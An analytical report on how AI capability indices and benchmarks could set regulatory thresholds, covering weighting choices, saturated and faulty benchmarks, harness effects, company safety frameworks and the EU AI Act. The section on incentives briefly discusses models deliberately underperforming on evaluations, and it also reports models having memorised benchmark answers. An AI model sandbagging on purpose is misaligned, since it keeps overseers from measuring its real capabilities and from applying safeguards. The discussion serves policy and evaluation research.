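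The rule would also have to specify which thinking setting to use. On version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest setting than at its lowest. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap is 20 points, twice what it was before the update.

### When fair weightings disagree

Changing the benchmarks is not the only way to move a model across a threshold. Changing the weights is enough. Take two invented models, three benchmarks and a threshold of 60:

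| | Coding | Science | Office work | Equal weights | Half on office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 46 | **62** | 58 |
| Model B | 50 | 56 | 68 | 58 | **60.5** |

Equal weights are easy to defend if nobody has shown that one skill matters more. Giving office work half the weight and the other two skills a quarter each is also defensible, because most customers may use the models for office work. Under equal weights, A is ahead and is the only model that needs safeguards, but the second weighting puts B ahead, so only B needs them.

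Economists and statisticians faced this problem long before AI, in indices that rank countries by competitiveness or quality of life. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard guide from the OECD and the European Commission, treats weights as value judgements. It warns that equal weighting is also a judgement and can hide the lack of any better basis. The weights in an average also determine how much a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. On version 5.0.1, a 15-point gain on HLE-Diamond offsets a 10-point loss in research tasks. That may suit a buyer who wants a good all-round model, but there is no reason to think that dangers trade off at the same rate.

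The Handbook recommends testing how much the results depend on such choices by recalculating the index with other reasonable weights, scalings and sets of components. For the invented models, suppose office work has a weight of w and the other components share the rest equally. A then scores 70 − 24w and B scores 53 + 15w. Only A passes 60 when w is below about 42%, only B passes when w is above about 47%, and neither passes in between. A regulator who saw this would know that changing the weight by a few percentage points could change which model passes, and that no evidence could settle which weight is right.

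Artificial Analysis has in effect run a version of this test by publishing separate indices for professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each index weights capabilities by how often they come up in the profession's real work. Fable 5 led all six at launch, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported, but the order of the Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai models below it varied between indices. A threshold that only the leading model crosses may therefore give the same result under different weights, but one set in the middle of the rankings probably won't.

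Better test design can't fully remove this sensitivity. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) compares a multi-task benchmark to an election, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. It measures diversity by how much the models' rankings differ from task to task, and stability by how well the overall ranking holds up under changes that shouldn't matter. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were less stable. If every task ranks the models the same way, the weights hardly matter, but most of the tasks are then redundant.

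The benchmarks in version 5.0 are fairly diverse. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, yet scores 12 points below Opus 5.5 on the overall index. Zhang and Hardt's result does not carry over exactly, because they studied rankings and a threshold depends on a model's score. Still, the breadth that makes a general index attractive for spotting unlisted dangers also leaves its results open to dispute.

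### Keeping a threshold in place

The simplest remedy is to freeze the index and write the rule as "60 on version 4.1.1". Running the old tests would cost a frontier developer little. A full run of Fable 5 on the index cost $9,940 in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Keeping the tests the same is harder, because AI models do some of the grading and their makers withdraw old models. Artificial Analysis had to replace two withdrawn graders during the life of version 4.0. In August, a replacement raised Muse Spark's score by 2.7 points. Developers would also have years to tune their models, deliberately or not, to the tests that were not held out, which made up four fifths of the weight in version 4.1.

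A regulator could instead let the index change and convert the threshold. The six models in the table of falling scores have results on both versions 4.1 and 4.3, and a straight line fits them well:

new score ≈ 1.296 × old score − 28.5

The line reproduces every new score to within a point and converts the old threshold of 60 to about 49. Converting the threshold would have prevented the September failure, because Opus 5 and Fable 5 would have stayed above it and Sol below it, as before the change.

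Converting old scores to new ones with a fitted line would have worked poorly in October. A line through Astra, which gained 4 points, and GLM-5.3, which lost at least 10, would turn each old point into more than two new ones, so any error in the old score would more than double. Lines fitted to closed and open models might also give quite different thresholds, and companies near the threshold would have good reason to argue over which line to use.

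With version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index, a more thorough form of linking that covers the main language models since November 2022 and, according to IT之家, draws on the ECI's method. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses it instead of the Intelligence Index to chart progress over time. The Progress Index handles changing benchmarks much better than a single line does, but it lacks the Intelligence Index's openly chosen weights, and its old scores can change, as the ECI's can.

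Defining the threshold by a model instead of a number would have been the remedy that held up best through 2026. A rule could cover any model that scores at least as high as Claude Fable 5 on the current version of the index, which would avoid converting scores between versions. This rule would have covered Opus 5 in both July and September, and Fable 5.1 and Astra on their release. Sol would have stayed just below the threshold throughout.

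Using a reference model requires someone to run it on every new version of the index, so the model has to remain available. Fable 5 was unavailable for a time in June 2026, when it led the index. An open-weight reference avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy, but on version 5.0 the best open models already released scored 32, far below the frontier. A reference model also fixes only the level of the threshold, and models can still rank differently on different indices. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 was one point above Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index and two points below it on the ECI, so a rule with Fable 5 as its reference would have required safeguards for Opus 5 under the Intelligence Index but not under the ECI.

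## Saturated, leaked and faulty benchmarks

Freezing an index, or tying the threshold to a reference model, protects a rule against changes in the tests but not against wrong scores going into the index. Models may already score near the maximum on a test or have seen its answers in training, and some tests mark correct answers wrong. Two testers can also get very different scores from the same model on the same questions.

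### Precision falls near the top

The cost of saturation follows from the ECI's formula, p = σ(α(C − D)), where p is the model's predicted score. Differentiating with respect to the capability C shows how much the score rises for a small rise in capability:

dp/dC = α × p(1 − p)

This sensitivity peaks when the model scores 50%, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, against 0.0475 at 95%. That matters because real scores scatter around the curve. If the scatter has a standard deviation of τ, an estimate of capability from one benchmark has a standard error of about τ/(α × p(1 − p)). Statisticians define information as one divided by the square of the standard error, so

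information = α² × p²(1 − p)² / τ²

If two benchmarks have equal slopes and equal noise, one on which a model scores 50% gives (0.25/0.0475)², or about 28, times as much information as one on which it scores 95%. It would therefore take about 28 nearly solved benchmarks to measure the model as precisely as one half-solved benchmark. A benchmark on which the model scores 5% is as uninformative as one on which it scores 95%, because the curve is symmetrical.

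ARC-AGI, for example, has a slope of 0.21 per index point. If the noise is 3 percentage points, a score of 50% locates a model on the ECI to within about 0.6 points either way. A score of 95% locates it only to within 3 points, or two and a half months of frontier progress.

Equal noise is a simplification. Some of the noise comes from luck in which questions a model gets right, and that part shrinks near the top of the scale. If it were the only noise, the ratio would be about 5 instead of 28. The noise from faulty questions and differences in test conditions doesn't shrink in the same way, so the true ratio is probably between the two.

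Epoch AI finds that new benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics test. One wrong answer on Tier 4's 41 private problems would give that score, so the test can measure almost no further improvement.

The uncertainty is therefore large for the newest models, which are the ones a safeguard rule mostly concerns. A June estimate for Claude Fable 5, released that month, was 161, with a 90% range of 156 to 169. That range equals 11 months of frontier progress at 14 points a year. The narrower range that Epoch AI gave in September still contained the central estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A threshold of 162 would have required safeguards for Fable 5, estimated at 162.5, but not for the other three.

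Saturation only partly explains the wide intervals. Intervals also widen with distance from the ECI's anchors, and GPT-5.1, which scores less than half a point below GPT-5, has an interval of only 2.3 points. The four leading models share many benchmarks, and so some of their errors, which means their order may be more certain than the intervals suggest. But a level trigger compares each model with a fixed number, so the whole interval matters. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's internal index fell below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, so that index has the same weakness.

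### What three audits found

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after engineers had removed unfair problems from an older set.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that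 the description didn't specify. For example, one test requires a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

These percentages apply only to problems that o3 found hard, but 59.4% of those 138 problems is 82, or 16% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible to pass fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only 3 points above the record. In that case, the benchmark was almost saturated. Under the ECI's formula, however, a score of 84% would still be fairly informative, with more than half the sensitivity of a score of 50%. Including the benchmark in the fit would therefore lower the strongest models' ECI scores, and this error would carry significant weight.

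Leaked problems can raise a model's score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly when the project had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the problems, and OpenAI found evidence that exposure helps models pass, but it does not show how many points each model gained.

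Each error can make the other harder to detect. A hypothetical model that could solve 90% of the 418 problems without known flaws, and none of the others, would score 75%. If it had also memorised enough to pass 31 of the flawed problems, it would score 81%, which looks like an ordinary frontier result.

In February OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but by July it had retracted the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and 200 were confirmed as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. A separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

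If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points to a score, so at least 10 of the best model's 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks help the model because their tests barely check the requested feature and let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents named it in 4.1%. Leaked answers or lucky guesses could explain other passes. OpenAI had also found some leaks in SWE-bench Pro, though they were rarer and less severe.

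Keeping a benchmark private does not prevent errors in its questions. FrontierMath's problems are original and mostly private, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Privacy may have delayed the discovery of the errors, since few outsiders could check the questions.

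### Which way the errors push

The effect of a benchmark fault on an index depends on how the index combines scores. A joint fit such as the ECI can absorb a fault that affects every model alike, because it estimates the benchmark as harder or easier than it is. A weighted average has no difficulty parameter, so the same fault changes the total. If a fault lowers every model's score by 16 percentage points on a benchmark with a weight of 10%, the index falls by 1.6 points.

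| Error | Fitted index | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct answers | Mostly cancels, but the strongest models come out too low | All models come out too low |
| Tests accept incomplete answers | Mostly cancels, but the weakest models come out too high | All models come out too high |
| Some models have seen the answers | Those models come out too high, and the others slightly too low | Those models come out too high |

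The most worrying fault for a safeguard rule is correct answers being rejected. This makes the strongest models look weaker than they are, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. Leaked tests are more likely to cause false alarms. They can also cause misses in a fitted index if most models have seen a test and one strong model has not. The test's estimated difficulty is then too low, so failing it lowers the strong model's score too much.

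Combining many benchmarks often dilutes all these errors. If an index gives 40 benchmarks equal weight, a benchmark that overstates a model's capability by 6 points raises the index by only 0.15 points. But saturation undoes much of this dilution. Suppose a frontier model scores 95% on 35 of the benchmarks and 50% on the other five, and all 40 have the same slope and noise. By the information formula, the five hard benchmarks supply about 80% of the information. Each then has an effective weight of about 16% instead of 2.5%, so a 6-point error in one of them moves the index by about one point.

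Dilution also fails when benchmarks share an error. If any two benchmarks have errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over k of them is

τ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

where τ is now the standard deviation of each one's error. With 40 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, the average is only about as precise as three benchmarks with unrelated errors. Even an unlimited number of additional benchmarks would not bring it up to the precision of four.

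The correlation of 0.3 is invented, but examples of shared errors are easy to find. Both SWE-bench sets come from the public history of software projects, which many AI developers train on. The ECI counts Tier 4 of FrontierMath separately from the easier tiers, but around 40% of the problems in each set had errors. A developer that tunes its models to public tests will raise many scores at once, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than other developers.

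### Testing a guarded product

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound, safeguards can prevent a tester from measuring the model alone. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to act in fewer than 5% of sessions. Benchmarks contain far more advanced science than ordinary use does, and Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. It included those answers in the total, so the published score of 64.9 reflects the performance of both models.

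The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* compares the different choices other testers made. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the model scored 93.18% and ranked second with the fallback answers, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a general index might not show the problem at all.

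Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of the long tasks that make up Agents' Last Exam. The testers used Anthropic's Claude Code, where Opus 4.8 sometimes took over halfway through a task and the switch appeared only in a separate log. A tester who did not search that log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

The right score depends on the threat. A guarded score is relevant when the attacker uses the public product and cannot get around the classifiers. It is the wrong score when the attacker steals the weights or gets past the classifiers. It is also the wrong score for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for selected users.

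A safeguard rule based on the guarded score would also be circular. Once the safeguards lowered the score below the threshold, the rule would no longer require them, but removing them would push the score back up. The rule therefore has to use the unguarded model's score. Outsiders could not measure that score, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public. Even the guarded score is unstable, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. With its next large model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic addressed many complaints about fallbacks on harmless science questions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

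### The software around the model

A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. It can affect a benchmark score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

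ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies. With this harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, these features carry hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and condense long conversations, instead of leaving the model to manage its own notes. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. It scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on the effort setting.

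OpenAI had already argued for such features in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the game went on. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products, so the higher score is arguably more realistic.

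Scores from the two harnesses are easy to mix up. A comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely in September, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

Such gaps would be large on the ECI's scale. On a hypothetical benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 62.7% to 99.9% would add about 30 points to the capability estimate from that benchmark alone, or more than two years of progress. About 17 of those points would come from the rise to 98.6%, Astra's score with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, and are a real effect of the harness. Nearly 13 would come from the rise from 98.6% to 99.9%, almost entirely because of saturation.

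A fair comparison between companies requires the same harness for everyone, but a safety rule should be based on what the model can do with the best harness a capable attacker might build. Nobody knows that on release day. A better harness could take a model over the threshold months later, with no change to its weights. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, labelled separately, so a regulator can choose between them.

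### Who gains from a high score

At present, developers want high scores because they attract customers. Developers can choose which results to publish, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developer-reported figures might be cherry-picked. It counters this by running its own tests and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish a model's score whether it is high or low.

The same incentive affects which errors developers find. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified problems that a model kept failing, and examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's score seemed too low. A surprisingly high score gives a developer less reason to look for a fault. OpenAI deserves some credit for also publishing evidence that its own models had seen SWE-bench answers.

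A level trigger would reverse the usual incentive by giving any developer near the threshold a reason to seek a lower score. The developer could get one without lying by using the Standard harness and a low effort setting, counting refusals as failures and leaving a flawed test uncorrected. Each choice is defensible, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that harness and effort alone can take a model from 99.9% to 17.5%. Developers would still want to advertise strong results, which limits how much they would lower their scores. A rule could use this by counting the highest score anyone has published for a model, including in the developer's own marketing. That would not work for models kept for internal use, and it might lead developers to publish less.

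A model may also underperform on purpose, as models have in experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe. A fitted index can partly check for this, because a model that fails easy benchmarks and passes hard ones will have scores far from the fitted curves, which someone can then investigate. But a model that did somewhat worse on everything would still fit the curves, and the index would give it a lower capability. The same would happen if a developer used a weak harness on every benchmark.

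The usual remedies for these problems are held-out tests, whose questions the developer has never seen, and independent testers. OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks after its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Held-out questions prevent memorisation, but they don't prevent deliberate underperformance, and they can contain many errors, as FrontierMath's did. Testers can also be only partly independent. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

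Even a tester with no such ties usually has to send the secret questions to the developer's servers. Anthropic keeps all requests to Fable 5 for 30 days for safety monitoring, and ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model for that reason. A regulator could require developers to install the unguarded model on machines that the tester controls. That would keep the questions secret and prevent the classifiers from affecting the results, but it would also create one more place where someone could steal the weights.

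## Safety frameworks and the EU AI Act

Despite these measurement problems, EU law and several companies' safety frameworks already use general benchmark scores. Most of these rules use the scores as screening triggers for further tests. They differ most in how precisely they state the score and in what a developer must do until the tests are finished.

### Rules for developers behind the frontier

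Magic, a company that builds AI models for programming, has one of the few rules with a published number. The rule, which METR quotes from Magic's AGI Readiness Policy, applies when Magic's models "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run. Magic must then add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the models much further or releases them. If the evaluations are not ready, Magic promises to "halt further model development" until they are.

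The rule lets a small company put off the cost of building evaluations until its models are good enough to need them. But a false alarm could delay Magic by more than the few days needed for testing, because it might have to stop development while it writes the evaluations.

A score of 50% was roughly at the frontier when Magic chose it. METR's template for developers behind the frontier lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 48.8% on LiveCodeBench problems from April and May 2024. The best models of September 2026 score over 30 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI, so a competitive programming model would almost certainly pass 50% now. The clause also doesn't specify which months' LiveCodeBench problems to use, although the score depends on that choice.

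Magic's engineers run the test themselves. They must tell the company's leadership and board immediately if a model passes the threshold, and the board receives the current scores every quarter. In December 2025, METR counted Magic's policy as one of twelve in existence. It is unknown whether a Magic model has ever triggered it.

METR's template applies the same idea to several benchmarks. To stay in the light regime, "a model must underperform all of these benchmark scores". METR leaves each developer to fill in the scores but provides reference values. For GPT-4o, these are 85.7% on MMLU, 76.6% on the mathematics test MATH and 91.0% on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks.

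The template sets these scores below the best of early 2024, and it sets its thresholds on hazard-related tests well below the scores of both human experts and the leading models of that time. Because the scores and thresholds are fixed, the template will catch a growing share of new models as the field advances. This errs on the side of safety, but if the template eventually catches every new model, it will no longer separate the riskier ones from the rest.

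Once a model has triggered the intensive evaluations, the developer must repeat them at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one evaluated. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluations that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development.

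Under the template, developers would also forecast when they will reach the thresholds, and discuss the forecasts and scores with an outside auditor every three to six months. A forecast could let a company like Magic avoid a halt, because the company would know when to start building its evaluations. The template is an example draft and binds only developers that adopt it.

### Microsoft's leading indicators

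Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses general benchmarks, which it calls leading indicators, as early warnings. The benchmarks cover general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft regards these skills as precursors of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The central rule is that "any model demonstrating frontier capabilities is then subject to a deeper capability assessment".

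The framework gives no score at which a model counts as frontier, so an outsider cannot check whether Microsoft has applied the rule correctly. It does require that the best models typically score below 70% on a qualifying benchmark, and that the benchmark measure an advanced general skill with enough questions to average out random variation in the answers. The 70% limit is sensible because, by the information formula for saturated tests and assuming equal noise, a benchmark on which a model scores 70% still gives about 71% as much information as one on which it scores 50%.

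The deeper assessment rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards before release, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. Every model that must undergo the leading-indicator tests gets baseline security protection, regardless of its scores.

Microsoft runs these tests at several points during training, before release and at least every six months. Since its February 2026 revision, the framework has covered every model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. It also covers models that Microsoft has fine-tuned with more than a third of the base model's training compute. If the base model is another company's and Microsoft does not know its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. In these cases Microsoft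 uses compute to choose which models to benchmark, then uses the results to choose which ones get the deeper assessment.

Microsoft calls general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator at present, but it intends to move towards more direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those improve. Supporters of a capability index would give general benchmark scores a larger role. Microsoft reviews the framework at least once a year. The document lists no models that have gone on to the deeper assessment.

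### Ratios, reference models and refusal rates

METR quotes a similar rule from G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, that uses another organisation's model as a reference. If evaluators have found that model to be definitively below a danger threshold, and G42's model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This avoids relying on a number that goes out of date. The benchmarks also concern the hazard itself, so G42 does not have to infer danger from general ability.

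Naver, a South Korean internet company, evaluates its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has "increased six times". Benchmark scores seem unsuited to measuring this, because a model that scores 20% would have to reach 120%. A ratio of ECI scores would not work either, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Naver suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator, and a sixfold rise in that can be measured. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that METR surveyed similarly used a fourfold rise in effective compute to trigger a full assessment.

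xAI has published two numerical conditions for deployment. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and they must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These numbers measure a model's behaviour and its safeguards, so they say little about what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act attaches legal consequences to general capability. According to *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission information service, the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026 says that a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

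Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. This is the only numerical threshold in the article, which does not name a benchmark or set a score.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It then makes an overall assessment using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size or quality of the training data, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, and the AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive there. A model could therefore fall under the law because it works well as an agent, even if its training used less than 10^25 operations.

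The Commission could write a capability index into these rules without a new act of parliament. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". *Article 52*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives it a similar power over the criteria in Annex XIII. But under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. An index that only ranked models well would not meet the systemic risk part of that standard.

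Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has placed extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, including managing those risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail. One of its measures, quoted by METR, calls for light, often automated evaluations throughout a model's life. Developers choose when to run them, based on factors such as elapsed time, training compute or the compute used to answer questions. If the results are worrying, the developer must assess the model more broadly or deeply. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, even if it has a low benchmark score.

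### Why the law counts computation

Training compute suits a legal presumption because developers can count it and plan it in advance, so a provider can know before training that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The total also doesn't depend on the test harness or on whether the model refuses tasks or deliberately underperforms. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes this relationship as a solid empirical trend but not a strict law. Recital 111 treats 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold, for the Commission to adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

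A common rule of thumb for the compute used to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's learned numbers and the tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. By this rule, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, would pass 10^25 after about 4 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, would need about 23 trillion. The developers report roughly 15 trillion for Llama and 18 trillion for Qwen, which puts Llama above the threshold and Qwen below it.

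Yet Qwen seems to have been the more capable model. When Hobbhahn and colleagues tested both, Qwen scored 9 percentage points higher on hard science questions and 15 points higher on difficult mathematics, and trailed by less than 2 points on general knowledge and less than 1 point on programming. These were rough trial runs, but they illustrate the study's point that capability also depends on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations does not measure.

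Better algorithms weaken the threshold further. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two thirds every year, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take less than 4 × 10^23 after three years. A model with that capability could then stay far below the legal threshold, which would have to fall to keep covering such models.

Cheaper hardware, by contrast, is a reason to raise the threshold. As more companies can afford 10^25 operations, the presumption covers more models that are well behind the leaders, while the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Article 51 gives both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to amend the threshold, but the first can justify lowering it and the second raising it.

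A different problem is that the presumption counts only the computation used for training, while many recent models give better answers when they use more computation at run time. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's scores on the Artificial Analysis index differ by 23 points between thinking settings, with no difference in training compute. Teaching a model to reason does count as training, but the training total doesn't show how much longer reasoning will improve the model's answers. The Code of Practice lets developers use run-time computation as a reason to test a model again, but only if the model already comes under its rules.

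### An index designed for the Act

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a capability index that the EU could use to identify high-impact capabilities. They wrote as outside experts, and their study does not represent the Commission's position. They leave open whether their method would be a suitable technical tool under Article 51.

The index uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for summarising many related measurements with a few numbers. It works as follows:

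1. Run a wide range of models on the same benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, subtract the average score and divide by a measure of the spread, so that the benchmarks are on comparable scales.
3. Find the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models. This is the first principal component, which the study interprets as general capability.
4. Use those weights to score each new model, and compare the result with the score of a reference model.

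In an example with 33 models and four benchmarks, this gives

score = 3.27G + 2.60K + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here G, K, M and H are the model's results on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval, each as a fraction from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's results are 0.439, 0.735, 0.476 and 0.902, which give it a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The study uses this score as an example threshold but leaves the choice of reference model to the regulator.

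The first component accounts for 69% of the variation between models, so the score misses almost a third of it. After allowing for spread, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a simple average might do almost as well and be easier to explain. The formula gives a maximum score of 4.90 to a model that gets everything right, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11 by early 2025. Their saturation rule would help little, because it drops a benchmark only when the top three models are within 1 percentage point of its maximum. A benchmark could therefore stay in the index with scores at 97%, where it gives about one seventy-fourth as much information as at 50%, again assuming equal noise.

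The study found that the ranking of models was robust. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the benchmark results, fewer than 2% of model pairs changed order. Whether a model crosses a threshold is more sensitive to such errors. By the formula, they give the combined score a standard deviation of about 0.13, and Mistral Large scored only 0.05 below GPT-4o. Another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have taken it over the threshold.

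A more serious error involved DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that kept running out of tokens before it answered. It ranked 31st of the 33 models, below a small version of Llama 2. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and stress that a real system would need much more rigorous testing. The mistake might have gone unnoticed in practice, because they suggest saving money by first running MMLU-Pro alone and clearing any model that scores below 65%. R1 scored 49.9%, so it would not have taken the other tests. If a test cuts a model's reasoning short, a benchmark rule can therefore miss capabilities that depend on run-time reasoning, as a compute threshold can.

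The study is one of six in a JRC collection that AI Watch (2025), the Commission's AI monitoring service, expects to inform work on the Act. Another study in the collection, on safety benchmarks, recommends running the more expensive safety evaluations only on models that exceed a capability threshold. A capability index used this way would be a screening trigger. Under Article 51, the same index would be a level trigger, because a finding of high-impact capabilities brings the legal duties directly.

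### Who measures, and which way the threshold moves

| Rule | Score | Who measures | What follows | How it is updated | Triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 50% on LiveCodeBench | Magic's engineers | Prepare evaluations and safeguards, or halt | By Magic | Unknown |
| METR's template | Any of several scores, left blank | Developer, in consultation with an auditor | Intensive evaluations | Committee approves changes and publishes them | Example draft only |
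| Microsoft | Unpublished frontier level on general benchmarks | Microsoft | Deeper assessment | Review at least yearly | Framework lists no cases |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations; Article 51 sets no benchmark score | Provider counts; Commission can designate | Risk-management duties | Delegated acts | Compute threshold passed, by estimate, by Llama 3.1 405B |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | Combined score of a reference model | Provider or regulator | Model counts as having high-impact capabilities | Every six months | Proposal only |

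Under most of these rules, the provider that would face extra requirements after a high score also measures the score. As a partial remedy, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator prescribe how to run each test. If the regulator then got a substantially better result with the methods the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count. This would discourage providers from getting low scores through careless testing, but it would not catch a model that also underperforms when the regulator tests it.

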